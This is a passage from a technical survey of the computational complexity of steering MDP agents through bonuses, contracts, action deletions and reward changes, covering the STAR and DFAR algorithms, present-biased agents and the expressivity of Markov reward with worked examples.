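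Another way to deal with the jumps is to assume that the agent doesn't always pick the best action. Suppose the agent in branch 1 follows a softmax rule and does the favour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.1)), where x is the bonus minus the 0.3 it loses by doing the favour. It then does the favour 47.5% of the time with a bonus of 0.29 and 52.5% of the time with a bonus of 0.31, so small improvements to the bonus have a measurable effect. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses softmax policies in one version of its method for steering several agents at once. The method follows gradients to a stationary point, where small changes bring no further gain but which may be far from the best set of bonuses. It improved the designer's result in a gridworld with random transitions.

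### Tree-shaped tasks

For some kinds of task, Ben-Porat and colleagues found fast algorithms that come close to the best result. These algorithms start from the cheapest bonus that makes the agent choose action a in state s:

bonus = Q(s, agent's usual action) − Q(s, a)

Both Q-values are computed from the agent's own reward, without bonuses. This works even if the designer also gives bonuses for later actions, because the smallest sufficient bonuses only compensate the agent for what it gives up, leaving its expected return from every state unchanged. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.0429 per step forever is worth 0.0429/(1 − 0.95) ≈ 0.857, which is what the agent would have earned by walking to the goal. The designer can therefore calculate the bonus for each action separately.

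Their first algorithm, STAR, handles tasks shaped like a tree, in which only one earlier state leads to each state. Actions may have random results. STAR works as follows:

1. Compute the price of every action with the formula above.
2. Divide the budget into small units of size ε.
3. Start at the leaves and work back to the root. For each state and each possible budget, try every action, subtract its price (rounded up to a whole unit) and divide the rest among the next states in the best way. Store the highest expected reward for the designer.
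4. Follow the stored choices from the root down and read off the bonuses.

In the three-branch task, units of 0.1 are enough. The table shows the highest total value as the algorithm adds one branch at a time:

| Budget | Branch 1 | Branches 1 and 2 | All three branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

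For the last entry, the algorithm compares two options. Leaving out branch 3 gives 0.9. Including it uses 0.5 of the budget, leaves 0.2 for the other branches, and gives 0.7 in total. The algorithm never has to list all the sets of branches.

Rounding wastes some of the budget. If branches 1 and 2 cost 0.31 and 0.39, they would still fit into 0.7, but STAR would round both prices up to 0.4 and reject the pair. It therefore needs up to one additional unit per state. With a budget of B + ε|S|, where |S| is the number of states, it guarantees at least the reward that the best bonuses would achieve with B. If the designer allows a budget of (1 + α)B, the running time is on the order of

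|A| × |S| × k × (|S|/α)³

where |A| is the number of actions and k is the largest number of states that can follow any one state. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the size of the problem and 1/α is called a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. The extra budget becomes unnecessary if the agent is willing to accept slightly less than its best return.

The horizon doesn't appear in this formula, but it limits the depth of the tree, and the number of states can grow exponentially with depth. A tree with two branches at every state has 2,047 states at depth 10. For this tree, with two actions and 10% more budget, the formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, and each further level multiplies this by about 16. STAR is fast compared with trying every policy, but it isn't practical for large trees unless it needs far fewer operations than the formula gives.

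### Deterministic tasks with a fixed horizon

STAR fails when several routes lead to the same state, because that state would have a separate budget for each route. Ben-Porat and colleagues' second algorithm, DFAR, allows shared states but requires every action to have a predictable result. Computing the best bonuses for such tasks is still NP-hard, because finding the best route within the budget is equivalent to finding the shortest path through a network within a weight limit, which is known to be NP-hard.

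In a deterministic environment, a designer with a bonus budget of B can get the agent to take a route if and only if the route is worth at most B less to the agent than its favourite. In an example from the paper, the agent's favourite route is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the designer. A second route is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the designer, and a third is worth 6 to the agent and 5 to the designer. A budget of 1 is enough to get the agent to take the second route, and a budget of 2 is enough for the third.

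DFAR finds these pairs of values without listing every route:

1. Round all rewards to multiples of ε.
2. Start from the final states with the pair (0, 0). For each earlier state, take every action and add its two rewards to each pair stored at the next state.
3. Discard any pair if another is at least as good for both sides and better for one. For example, a route worth 5 to the agent and 4 to the designer loses to the one worth 6 and 5.
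4. At the start, keep the pairs within B of the agent's best value and pick the one with the highest value for the designer. Follow the route that produced it and pay the price of each action along the way.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each side has about H/ε possible totals, and there are about (H/ε)² possible pairs. Step 3 keeps at most one pair for each of the agent's totals. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, this cuts the number of pairs per state from about 100 million to at most about 10,000.

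If the rewards are already multiples of ε, DFAR finds the best bonuses. Otherwise each step can add an error of ε, so with a budget of B + Hε the designer gets at least the best reward for budget B minus Hε. The running time is on the order of

|S| × |A| × (H²/ε) × log(|A|H/ε)

One factor of H comes from the number of possible totals. The second appears when the agent can return to earlier states, because the algorithm then needs a separate copy of every state for each time step. Keeping the total error Hε below a fixed δ adds a third factor, because the unit ε must shrink to δ/H. The running time then grows as H³, apart from the logarithm, so a task ten times as long takes over 1,000 times as much work.

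Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random tasks with five layers of ten states and ten actions per state. Without bonuses, the designer earned 2.5 on average. DFAR's average reward was above its guarantee at every ε and approached the optimum as ε shrank. But each task had only 100,000 routes, few enough to check them all, so the tests are little evidence of how DFAR performs on long tasks. Neither algorithm handles tasks that have both random transitions and shared states, as most games and robot tasks do.

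### Paying for a policy that is already chosen

The problem becomes much easier if the designer has already decided what the agent should do. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) uses a linear program to find the smallest bonuses that make the agent follow a given policy. A linear program minimises a weighted sum subject to linear conditions and can be solved in polynomial time. With the policy fixed, the agent's values depend linearly on the bonuses, so linear conditions can ensure that each chosen action is better than the alternatives by a small margin.

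These bonuses are given for states, not actions, so they cannot make every policy uniquely optimal. Suppose there are two states, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. No state bonuses can make staying strictly better in both. If one state is worth more, moving to it from the other is better, and if they are worth the same, staying and moving are equally good. Bonuses for particular actions avoid this problem.

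When the designer hasn't chosen a policy, the conditions depend on the policy that the program must find. Zhang and Parkes's value-based method therefore adds a variable for each action in each state, which is 1 if the agent chooses that action and 0 otherwise. This makes the problem a mixed-integer program, for which no polynomial-time method is known in general. They tested the method on a grid in which parents want their child to come home from school without stopping at the park. Tasks with 16 states took about 20 seconds on a desktop computer with a Pentium 4 processor, and tasks with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. The time roughly doubled with each extra state. At that rate, a task with 40 states would have taken about ten years on the same computer. Listing the policies would have been far slower, since a task with 20 states and five actions in each has about 9.5 × 10¹³ policies.

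The designer may also not know the agent's reward. Zhang and Parkes handle this by guessing a reward that fits the agent's behaviour and offering bonuses that would work if the guess were right. If the agent doesn't respond as predicted, its response rules out that guess and many similar ones. With their best way of guessing, the value-based method needed fewer than seven rounds on average. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives a polynomial-time version for a policy chosen in advance, and with high probability its number of rounds grows only logarithmically.

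### An agent of unknown type

Even without a budget limit, uncertainty about the agent can make the problem hard. The designer studied by Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, wants the agent to reach a target with the highest possible probability and to pay as little as possible. The designer pays a bonus only when the agent takes the action that carries it. The agent is short-sighted and compares only immediate rewards and bonuses, so the price of an action is

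highest immediate reward in the state − immediate reward of the action + a tiny margin

In the corridor, such an agent gets no immediate reward for either move in cell 0, so any positive bonus would keep it there, even one far below 0.043.

The margin is necessary because Savas and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent acts against the designer. An offer that only matches what the agent gives up therefore fails, while any larger offer works. Since there is no smallest successful offer, they look for a total within ε of the lower limit.

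If the designer knows the agent's reward, the bonus needed to induce each action is fixed. The designer can then find the policy that reaches the target with the smallest total bonus by solving linear programs, so this version of the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

Now suppose the agent is one of several types. At a crossroads, one type demands a bonus of 1 to take the left road to the target and 3 to take the right. Another type demands 3 for the left road and 1 for the right. A designer who makes both types take the same road must offer 3. Offering slightly more than 1 on both roads is cheaper, because each type takes the road it minds less. The agent's choice also reveals its type, which may help the designer save money later.

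The full problem is to minimise the payment to the most expensive type when every offer can depend on everything the agent has done. Savas and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard. The proof turns each logical question of the form "is there an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ …" into a task. The designer's offers set the odd-numbered variables, chance sets the others, and each type of agent stands for one condition the variables must meet. The designer can keep the payment within a given limit only if the answer to the question is yes.

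If the offers for a state must stay the same whatever happened before, the problem becomes NP-complete, even if every action has a predictable result. It is also NP-complete if the designer may offer a bonus for only one action in each state, even when the agent's rewards don't depend on the state. These restrictions make the best offers easier to compute than without them, but they can raise the cost because the designer can't use what the agent's earlier choices revealed.

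The problem can again be solved in polynomial time if one type dominates, meaning that it needs at least as large a bonus as every other type for every action in every state. Suppose one type at the crossroads needs a bonus of 1 to go left and 2 to go right, and another needs 2 to go left and 3 to go right. A bonus of slightly more than 2 for going left moves both. The designer can plan for the dominant type alone without increasing the worst-case total bonus. The other type then receives more than it needs, which would matter to a designer who cared about the average total.

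Savas and colleagues also extend the method to an agent that plans in blocks of N steps. They make N copies of each state, one for each position in the block, then solve the larger problem and give the agent its offers N at a time. This problem is no easier than the one with a short-sighted agent.

In the first test, a shop wanted a customer of one of three types to buy four products. A mixed-integer program found the best discounts in 0.4 seconds. The shop first discounted only the product that would be hardest to sell later. It then discounted all the others at once, and the customer's choice showed which products the customer grouped together.

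In a second, larger test, a ride company wanted to bring a driver of one of three types to a chosen part of Austin, which was divided into 54 regions. The exact method ran out of memory after six hours. A local search finished in 26 minutes and found a solution that cost at most 1.52 times the lowest possible amount. Savas and colleagues could calculate this limit without knowing the best solution, because no solution can cost less than the company would pay if it knew the driver's type.

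### Contracts under a budget

Economists study a related problem in which the principal sees the outcome of the agent's work but not the action, and promises payments based on the outcome. According to the survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a linear program gives the best contract for one agent who picks one action from a list. The problem gets harder when an agent can combine actions or the principal can hire any group of agents, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions or agents.

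Budgets lead to knapsack problems here too. *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (2025) covers teams whose members' contributions add up. Finding the best contract for such a team is NP-hard, but there is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. In *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (2025), the agent has its own limited budget and faces a knapsack problem when choosing its actions, so it may be unable to find its best response quickly. The paper's method is therefore designed to find a nearly optimal contract and a set of actions that is nearly best for the agent. The MDP models avoid this complication by assuming that the agent always finds its best policy.

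Even a good approximation can be hard to compute. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a principal who approaches n workers in turn and must never exceed the budget. If the number of outcomes is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees at least 1/16 of the best value. With arbitrarily many actions and outcomes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee substantially more than 1/n, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers a principal who can pay to inspect an AI agent's work before deciding on the payment. Finding a contract within any constant factor of the best is NP-hard in general, although some restricted cases can be solved in polynomial time. In the proof, each inspection can reveal some of the agent's possible bad actions, and the principal has to find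 the smallest set of inspections that covers them all.

These results don't apply directly to bonuses in an MDP, where the designer can see and reward each action. But they show that a small increase in budget, though enough to make STAR and DFAR easy, doesn't make every incentive problem easy.

### From the worst case to practice

For bonuses in MDPs, the difficulty depends on the assumptions as follows:

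| Designer's aim | Agent | Complexity | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induce one given policy as cheaply as possible | Plans ahead, known reward | Polynomial | Linear program |
| Get the most from a limited budget | Plans ahead, known reward | NP-hard | Mixed-integer program |
| The same, in a tree-shaped task | Plans ahead, known reward | NP-hard | STAR, with slightly more budget |
| The same, in a deterministic task with a fixed horizon | Plans ahead, known reward | NP-hard | DFAR, with an error of up to Hε |
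| Reach a target at the lowest cost, with no budget limit | Short-sighted, known reward | Polynomial | Linear programs |
| The same | Short-sighted, several types, one dominant | Polynomial | Linear programs |
| The same, with offers that ignore the past | Short-sighted, several types | NP-complete | Mixed-integer program or local search |
| The same, with offers that adapt | Short-sighted, several types | PSPACE-hard | No general method given |

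NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm is likely to solve every instance exactly, but a particular designer's task may still be easy. The three-branch knapsack can be solved with a small table because its costs are round numbers, and the shop's discounts took less than a second to compute. The task may also be easier if the designer knows that one type of agent dominates or already has a suitable policy in mind. Many designers don't need the best bonuses. The ride company could use a plan that cost up to 52% more than the best, and the methods that search for reward functions by training agents on them aren't guaranteed to find an optimum either.

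Even a polynomial algorithm can be slow, because its running time depends on the number of states. In the shop example, a state is the set of products the customer has bought. Four products give 16 states, but 40 give about 1.1 trillion, which is too many for any method that has to list them all.

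## The difficulty of computing which actions to rule out

A designer who knows the environment and may delete any action can find the best deletions in polynomial time by solving the MDP for the designer's own reward and deleting every action except the best one in each state. The agent then follows the designer's policy, whatever its own reward is. In the three-branch knapsack task, deleting "do nothing" in every branch gives the designer an expected reward of (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 ≈ 0.533, compared with 0.3 for the best bonuses within the budget of 0.7. Deletion does better because the designer doesn't have to use bonuses to make up for the reward the agent loses.

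Computing which actions to rule out becomes hard if one restriction has to work in many situations, if the designer can delete only a few actions, or if the agent may give up. It is also hard if the designer can't delete actions and has to discourage them by changing the rewards as little as possible.

### One set of tools for many tasks

An action mask can differ from state to state, but a designer sometimes has to choose one set of actions to use throughout. Suppose an agent faces six tasks and the designer wants to give it as few tools as possible. Tool A works for tasks 1, 2 and 3, tool B for tasks 4, 5 and 6, and tool C for tasks 2, 3 and 4. Tools A and B are enough for all six tasks. A designer who starts with C, which also works for three tasks, has to add both A and B.

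Finding the smallest sufficient set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Repeatedly adding the tool that covers the most remaining tasks is fast, and for n tasks it needs at most about 1 + ln n times the smallest possible number of tools. For 100 tasks, that is 5.6 times as many. If the designer could choose a separate tool for each task, they would only need to check which tools work.

### A limited number of deletions

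Now suppose the designer may delete at most two edges from this network, in which an agent looks for the cheapest route to the goal:

| Edge | Cost |
|---|---|
| Start to a | 1 |
| a to b | 1 |
| b to goal | 1 |
| Start to b | 3 |
| a to goal | 3 |
| Start to goal, which the designer prefers | 4.5 |

The shortest route goes through a and b and has length 3. Deleting any one of its three edges leaves a shortest route of length 4, so all three deletions look equally good. But if the designer deletes the edge from a to b, two separate routes of length 4 remain, and one more deletion can't block both. Deleting the edge from the start to a and the edge from the start to b forces the agent to take the direct edge.

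Choosing which edges to delete is at least as hard as a known NP-hard problem, which asks whether deleting at most k edges can raise the length of the shortest path to at least ℓ. Any network with whole-number edge lengths can be given an extra edge of length ℓ − 0.5 that runs directly from the start to the goal. Suppose the designer wants the agent to take this edge and so never deletes it. The agent takes it if and only if every other route has a length of at least ℓ, so a fast way to choose the deletions would also solve the NP-hard problem. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) uses a reduction from the same problem, and its result holds even when the designer cares about only one edge.

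For small k, the designer can try every set of k deletions. A network with 100 edges has about 75 million sets of five edges, but about 17 trillion sets of ten. Belova and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can avoid a running time in which the exponent of the network's size rises with k.

Short routes make the search easier. The designer has to delete at least one edge on the agent's current route, since otherwise the agent would still take it. The designer can therefore try deleting each edge on that route, see where the agent goes next, and repeat. If no route has more than m edges, searching for k deletions takes at most mᵏ attempts, or 100,000 for ten edges and five deletions. Belova and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that change their plans. Searching this way helps little on long tasks, where routes of 1,000 edges and five deletions raise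 the limit to 10¹⁵ attempts.

### When fewer choices help the agent

Restriction can't raise the best return available to an ordinary agent, but it can help one that doesn't follow its own plans. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, model an agent with present bias, which counts the cost of the next step in full and multiplies everything later by a factor β below 1:

perceived cost of a route = cost of the next step + β × cost of all later steps

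The agent also multiplies the reward for finishing by β, and it gives up when the perceived cost exceeds the perceived reward. Ordinary discounting by γ doesn't produce this behaviour, because the weights of all later rewards grow by the same factor as time passes, so the ranking of plans stays the same. The model therefore describes people better than it describes standard reinforcement-learning agents.

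In Kleinberg and Oren's example, a student has three weeks to finish two projects. A week costs 1 with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. Finishing the course is worth 16, and β is 1/2, so the reward looks like 8. These are the perceived costs while the student has not yet done a project:

| Week | No project now | One project now | Both projects now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
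| 2 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | – | – | 9.0 |

The student puts off the work twice, then faces 9 units of effort for a reward that seems worth 8, and drops out. If the instructor requires one project by the end of week 2, the student does one that week, then faces only 4 more units of effort and finishes. This deadline deletes one node from the task graph and lowers the smallest reward that gets the student through the course from 18 to 12.

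Leaving one action per state, the easy solution for an ordinary agent, can fail here. Belova and colleagues describe a doctoral student who multiplies future costs and rewards by β = 1/3, so a reward of 24 looks like 8. After a first project costing 6, the student can do three more projects costing 2 each, or one costing 1 followed by one costing 6. The supervisor wants the student to finish with the project that costs 6. If the route to that project is the only one available, its perceived cost at the start is 6 + (1 + 6)/3 ≈ 8.33, which exceeds 8, so the student never begins.

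With the three smaller projects available, the perceived cost is 6 + (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 8, so the student begins. After the first project, the student switches to the supervisor's route because its perceived cost is 1 + 6/3 = 3, compared with 2 + (2 + 2)/3 ≈ 3.33 for the small projects. The student could also replace the last project with two others that cost 3 and 7, which would have a lower perceived cost when the time came. The supervisor has to delete that option but keep the three small projects, even though the student will never do them.

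### Finding the right deletions

Kleinberg and Oren left open how hard it is to find deletions that get a present-biased agent to the goal for a given reward. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) proved that the problem is NP-hard, even with no limit on the number of deletions. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) gave a different proof that covers every β strictly between 0 and 1. The problem is easy at both endpoints. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary planner and no deletion helps it. At β = 0 it ignores the future, including the reward, so it finishes only along a route on which every step takes no effort.

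Fomin and Strømme (2019), in *Time-inconsistent Planning: Simple Motivation Is Hard to Find*, proved that deciding which actions to rule out remains NP-complete even if the designer may leave only one state with more than one option.

Albers and Kraft also asked how close a fast algorithm can come to the smallest sufficient reward. Their algorithm deletes everything except one route, which it picks in one of two ways:

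- For a large β, it keeps the route with the lowest total cost d. A reward of d/β is always enough for this route, and no set of deletions works with a reward below d, so the algorithm pays at most 1/β times the minimum.
- For a small β, it keeps the route whose most expensive step is as cheap as possible. If that step costs c, the route needs a reward of at most c/β + nc in a graph with n nodes. Every other solution needs at least c/β, so the factor is at most 1 + βn.

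Switching between the two at β = 1/√n guarantees a factor of at most 1 + √n for any β, so with 100 nodes the designer might pay up to 11 times the minimum. Albers and Kraft proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of √n/4 or less, so no such algorithm can guarantee a much better factor.

Their paper also compares deletions with rewards placed along the way, and neither method always requires the smaller payment. Suppose a child with β = 1/3 is offered 1 euro to wash the family car. The car gets dirtier, so washing it on day i takes effort equivalent to i/50 euros, while waiting takes none. Washing it tomorrow always looks easier than washing it today, so the child waits until day 50 and then gives up. With a deadline on day 16, the child washes the car, because the effort of 0.32 is just below the perceived reward of 0.33. If the family can only add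 rewards and the job stays open for 60 days, it has to pay at least 3.60 euros.

In the second example, washing the car costs 1 and the family offers 10 euros for also cleaning a room, which costs 6. At the start, the whole plan has a perceived cost of 1 + (6 − 10)/3 ≈ −0.33, so the child washes the car. Cleaning the room then has a perceived net cost of 6 − 10/3 ≈ 2.67, so the child stops. The family gets a clean car without paying. If it used deletions and a reward for washing the car instead, it would have to pay at least 3 euros.

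Tang and colleagues proved that finding the smallest total of such rewards is NP-hard. Albers and Kraft, who count only the rewards that the agent collects, showed that even deciding whether that total can be zero is NP-complete. Allowing an approximation doesn't make this decision easier, whatever the factor, because any multiple of zero is zero.

### Discouraging actions through rewards

Sometimes a designer knows exactly which actions to rule out but can influence the agent only through its rewards. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study this case. The designer has a list of allowed actions for each state and looks for new rewards under which every policy within ε of the best uses only allowed actions in the states it reaches. Among these rewards, the designer wants to minimise

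distance between new and old rewards − λ × agent's score under the old rewards

The distance is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, the score is the expected return multiplied by 1 − γ, and λ sets how much the agent's performance matters.

Very large penalties would rule out the forbidden actions as a mask does, but they change the reward by a large amount. Finding the smallest change that rules out these actions is NP-hard, even if the designer ignores performance.

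The proof uses a version of the set cover problem in which every set has three elements and the chosen sets may not overlap. In the example with six tasks and three tools, the agent starts in a random task, where it can take a forbidden action or use any suitable tool. Each tool leads to its own state, and a tool beats the forbidden action by the required margin only once the reward in that state rises by 1. Raising the reward for tools A and B gives all six tasks a tool that meets the margin, and the Euclidean size of this change is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41.

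Raising the reward for all three tools would also fix the tasks, so the proof adds another state, in which the forbidden action leads to a random tool. If the total increase is much above 2, this action becomes too attractive. The designer therefore has to find two tools that cover all the tasks, or change the rewards in the task states. The proof includes many copies of each task, so the second option would require a very large number of reward changes.

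The number of copies determines how bad an approximation can be. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to find rewards whose cost is guaranteed to be within a factor of

√((number of states × number of actions)^(1 − p))

of the minimum. With 1,000 states, ten actions and p = 0.1, this factor is about 63.

Forcing the agent to follow one particular policy is much easier. The conditions are linear, as they are with bonuses for a policy chosen in advance, so Banihashem and colleagues can compute a nearly minimal change efficiently. If several actions are allowed, the designer also has to decide which one the agent should take in each state. With three allowed actions in each of 100 states, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations.

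The choice is easy if actions don't affect which state comes next, as when a program picks one article to show each new visitor. The designer can then treat each state separately, and the allowed action with the highest immediate reward needs the smallest change in rewards to become the best choice. Suppose a forbidden action has a reward of 10, two allowed actions have rewards of 6 and 4, and the required margin is 2. The smallest sufficient change lowers the 10 to 7 and raises the 6 to 9, and has size √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24. Lowering only the forbidden action's reward would require reducing it to 4, a change of size 6.

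For other tasks, Banihashem and colleagues use a local search. It starts with the best allowed policy and calculates the cost of forcing it. It then goes through the states this policy visits, forbids the policy's current action in one of them and finds the best policy that remains. If the new policy has a lower objective, the search continues from there, and otherwise it tries the next state. They compared it with two simpler methods in three small gridworlds, using λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The table shows the objective, so lower is better:

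| Gridworld | Force the best allowed policy | Force the policy with the smallest loss in Q-value | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the edge of a cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Avoid an action that an attacker could hijack | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Keep off the grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the last two gridworlds, the search reduced the reward changes needed by choosing a worse policy. In the second, it led the agent to a goal worth 5 instead of one worth 10, because this required less change to the reward. The search can never do worse than forcing the best allowed policy, since it starts there. The comparison doesn't show how far its results are from the minimum.

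### Rewards that express a given task

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) seems to suggest otherwise. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm that takes a designer's list of acceptable policies and either finds a reward under which all of them are optimal and every other policy is worse, or reports that no such reward exists.

The two results are compatible because the problems differ. Abel and colleagues build a reward from scratch, so they don't have to stay close to an existing one. They also require every acceptable policy to be optimal, so they don't have to choose which one to make optimal. Their running time is polynomial in the length of the list of acceptable policies, which can itself be exponential in the number of states. If the designer allowed three actions in each of 100 states, there would be 3^100 acceptable policies, too many to write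 out.

The algorithm is a linear program that compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time without lowering the policy's value. An unacceptable policy changed this way becomes a neighbour before it becomes optimal, so its original value is no higher than that neighbour's, and the acceptable policies all have higher values than the neighbours. With 20 states and five actions, each acceptable policy has at most 80 neighbours.

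For some lists of acceptable policies, no reward makes exactly those policies optimal. Suppose an agent alternates between two states, has the same two actions in each, and should use a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes both actions optimal in each state, so using the same action in both states is optimal too. An action mask also fails, because it has to allow both actions in each state and therefore allows all four policies.

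The linear program may need rewards of any size. If every reward has to be 0 or 1, as with a checklist of passed and failed items, deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard. Abel and colleagues prove this for a designer who specifies which policies should beat which others. They start from the problem of making each variable true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Each variable gets two final states, one for "true" and one for "false". An action that leads to either state with equal probability must be better than a guaranteed reward of 0 and worse than a guaranteed reward of 1, so exactly one of the two states gives a reward of 1. A condition such as "x, y or z is true" becomes an action that leads at random to one of the three matching states. This action must be better than a guaranteed reward of 0, so at least one of those states must give a reward of 1.

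A designer can also look for one reward that works in several environments. This takes polynomial time because a single linear program can combine the conditions for every environment. But there may be no solution even if each environment has one. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two environments. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the effects are reversed. The designer wants action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. If rewards depend only on the state, state 1 must have the higher reward in the first environment and state 2 must have the higher reward in the second. A mask that allows only the desired action in each state works in both environments.
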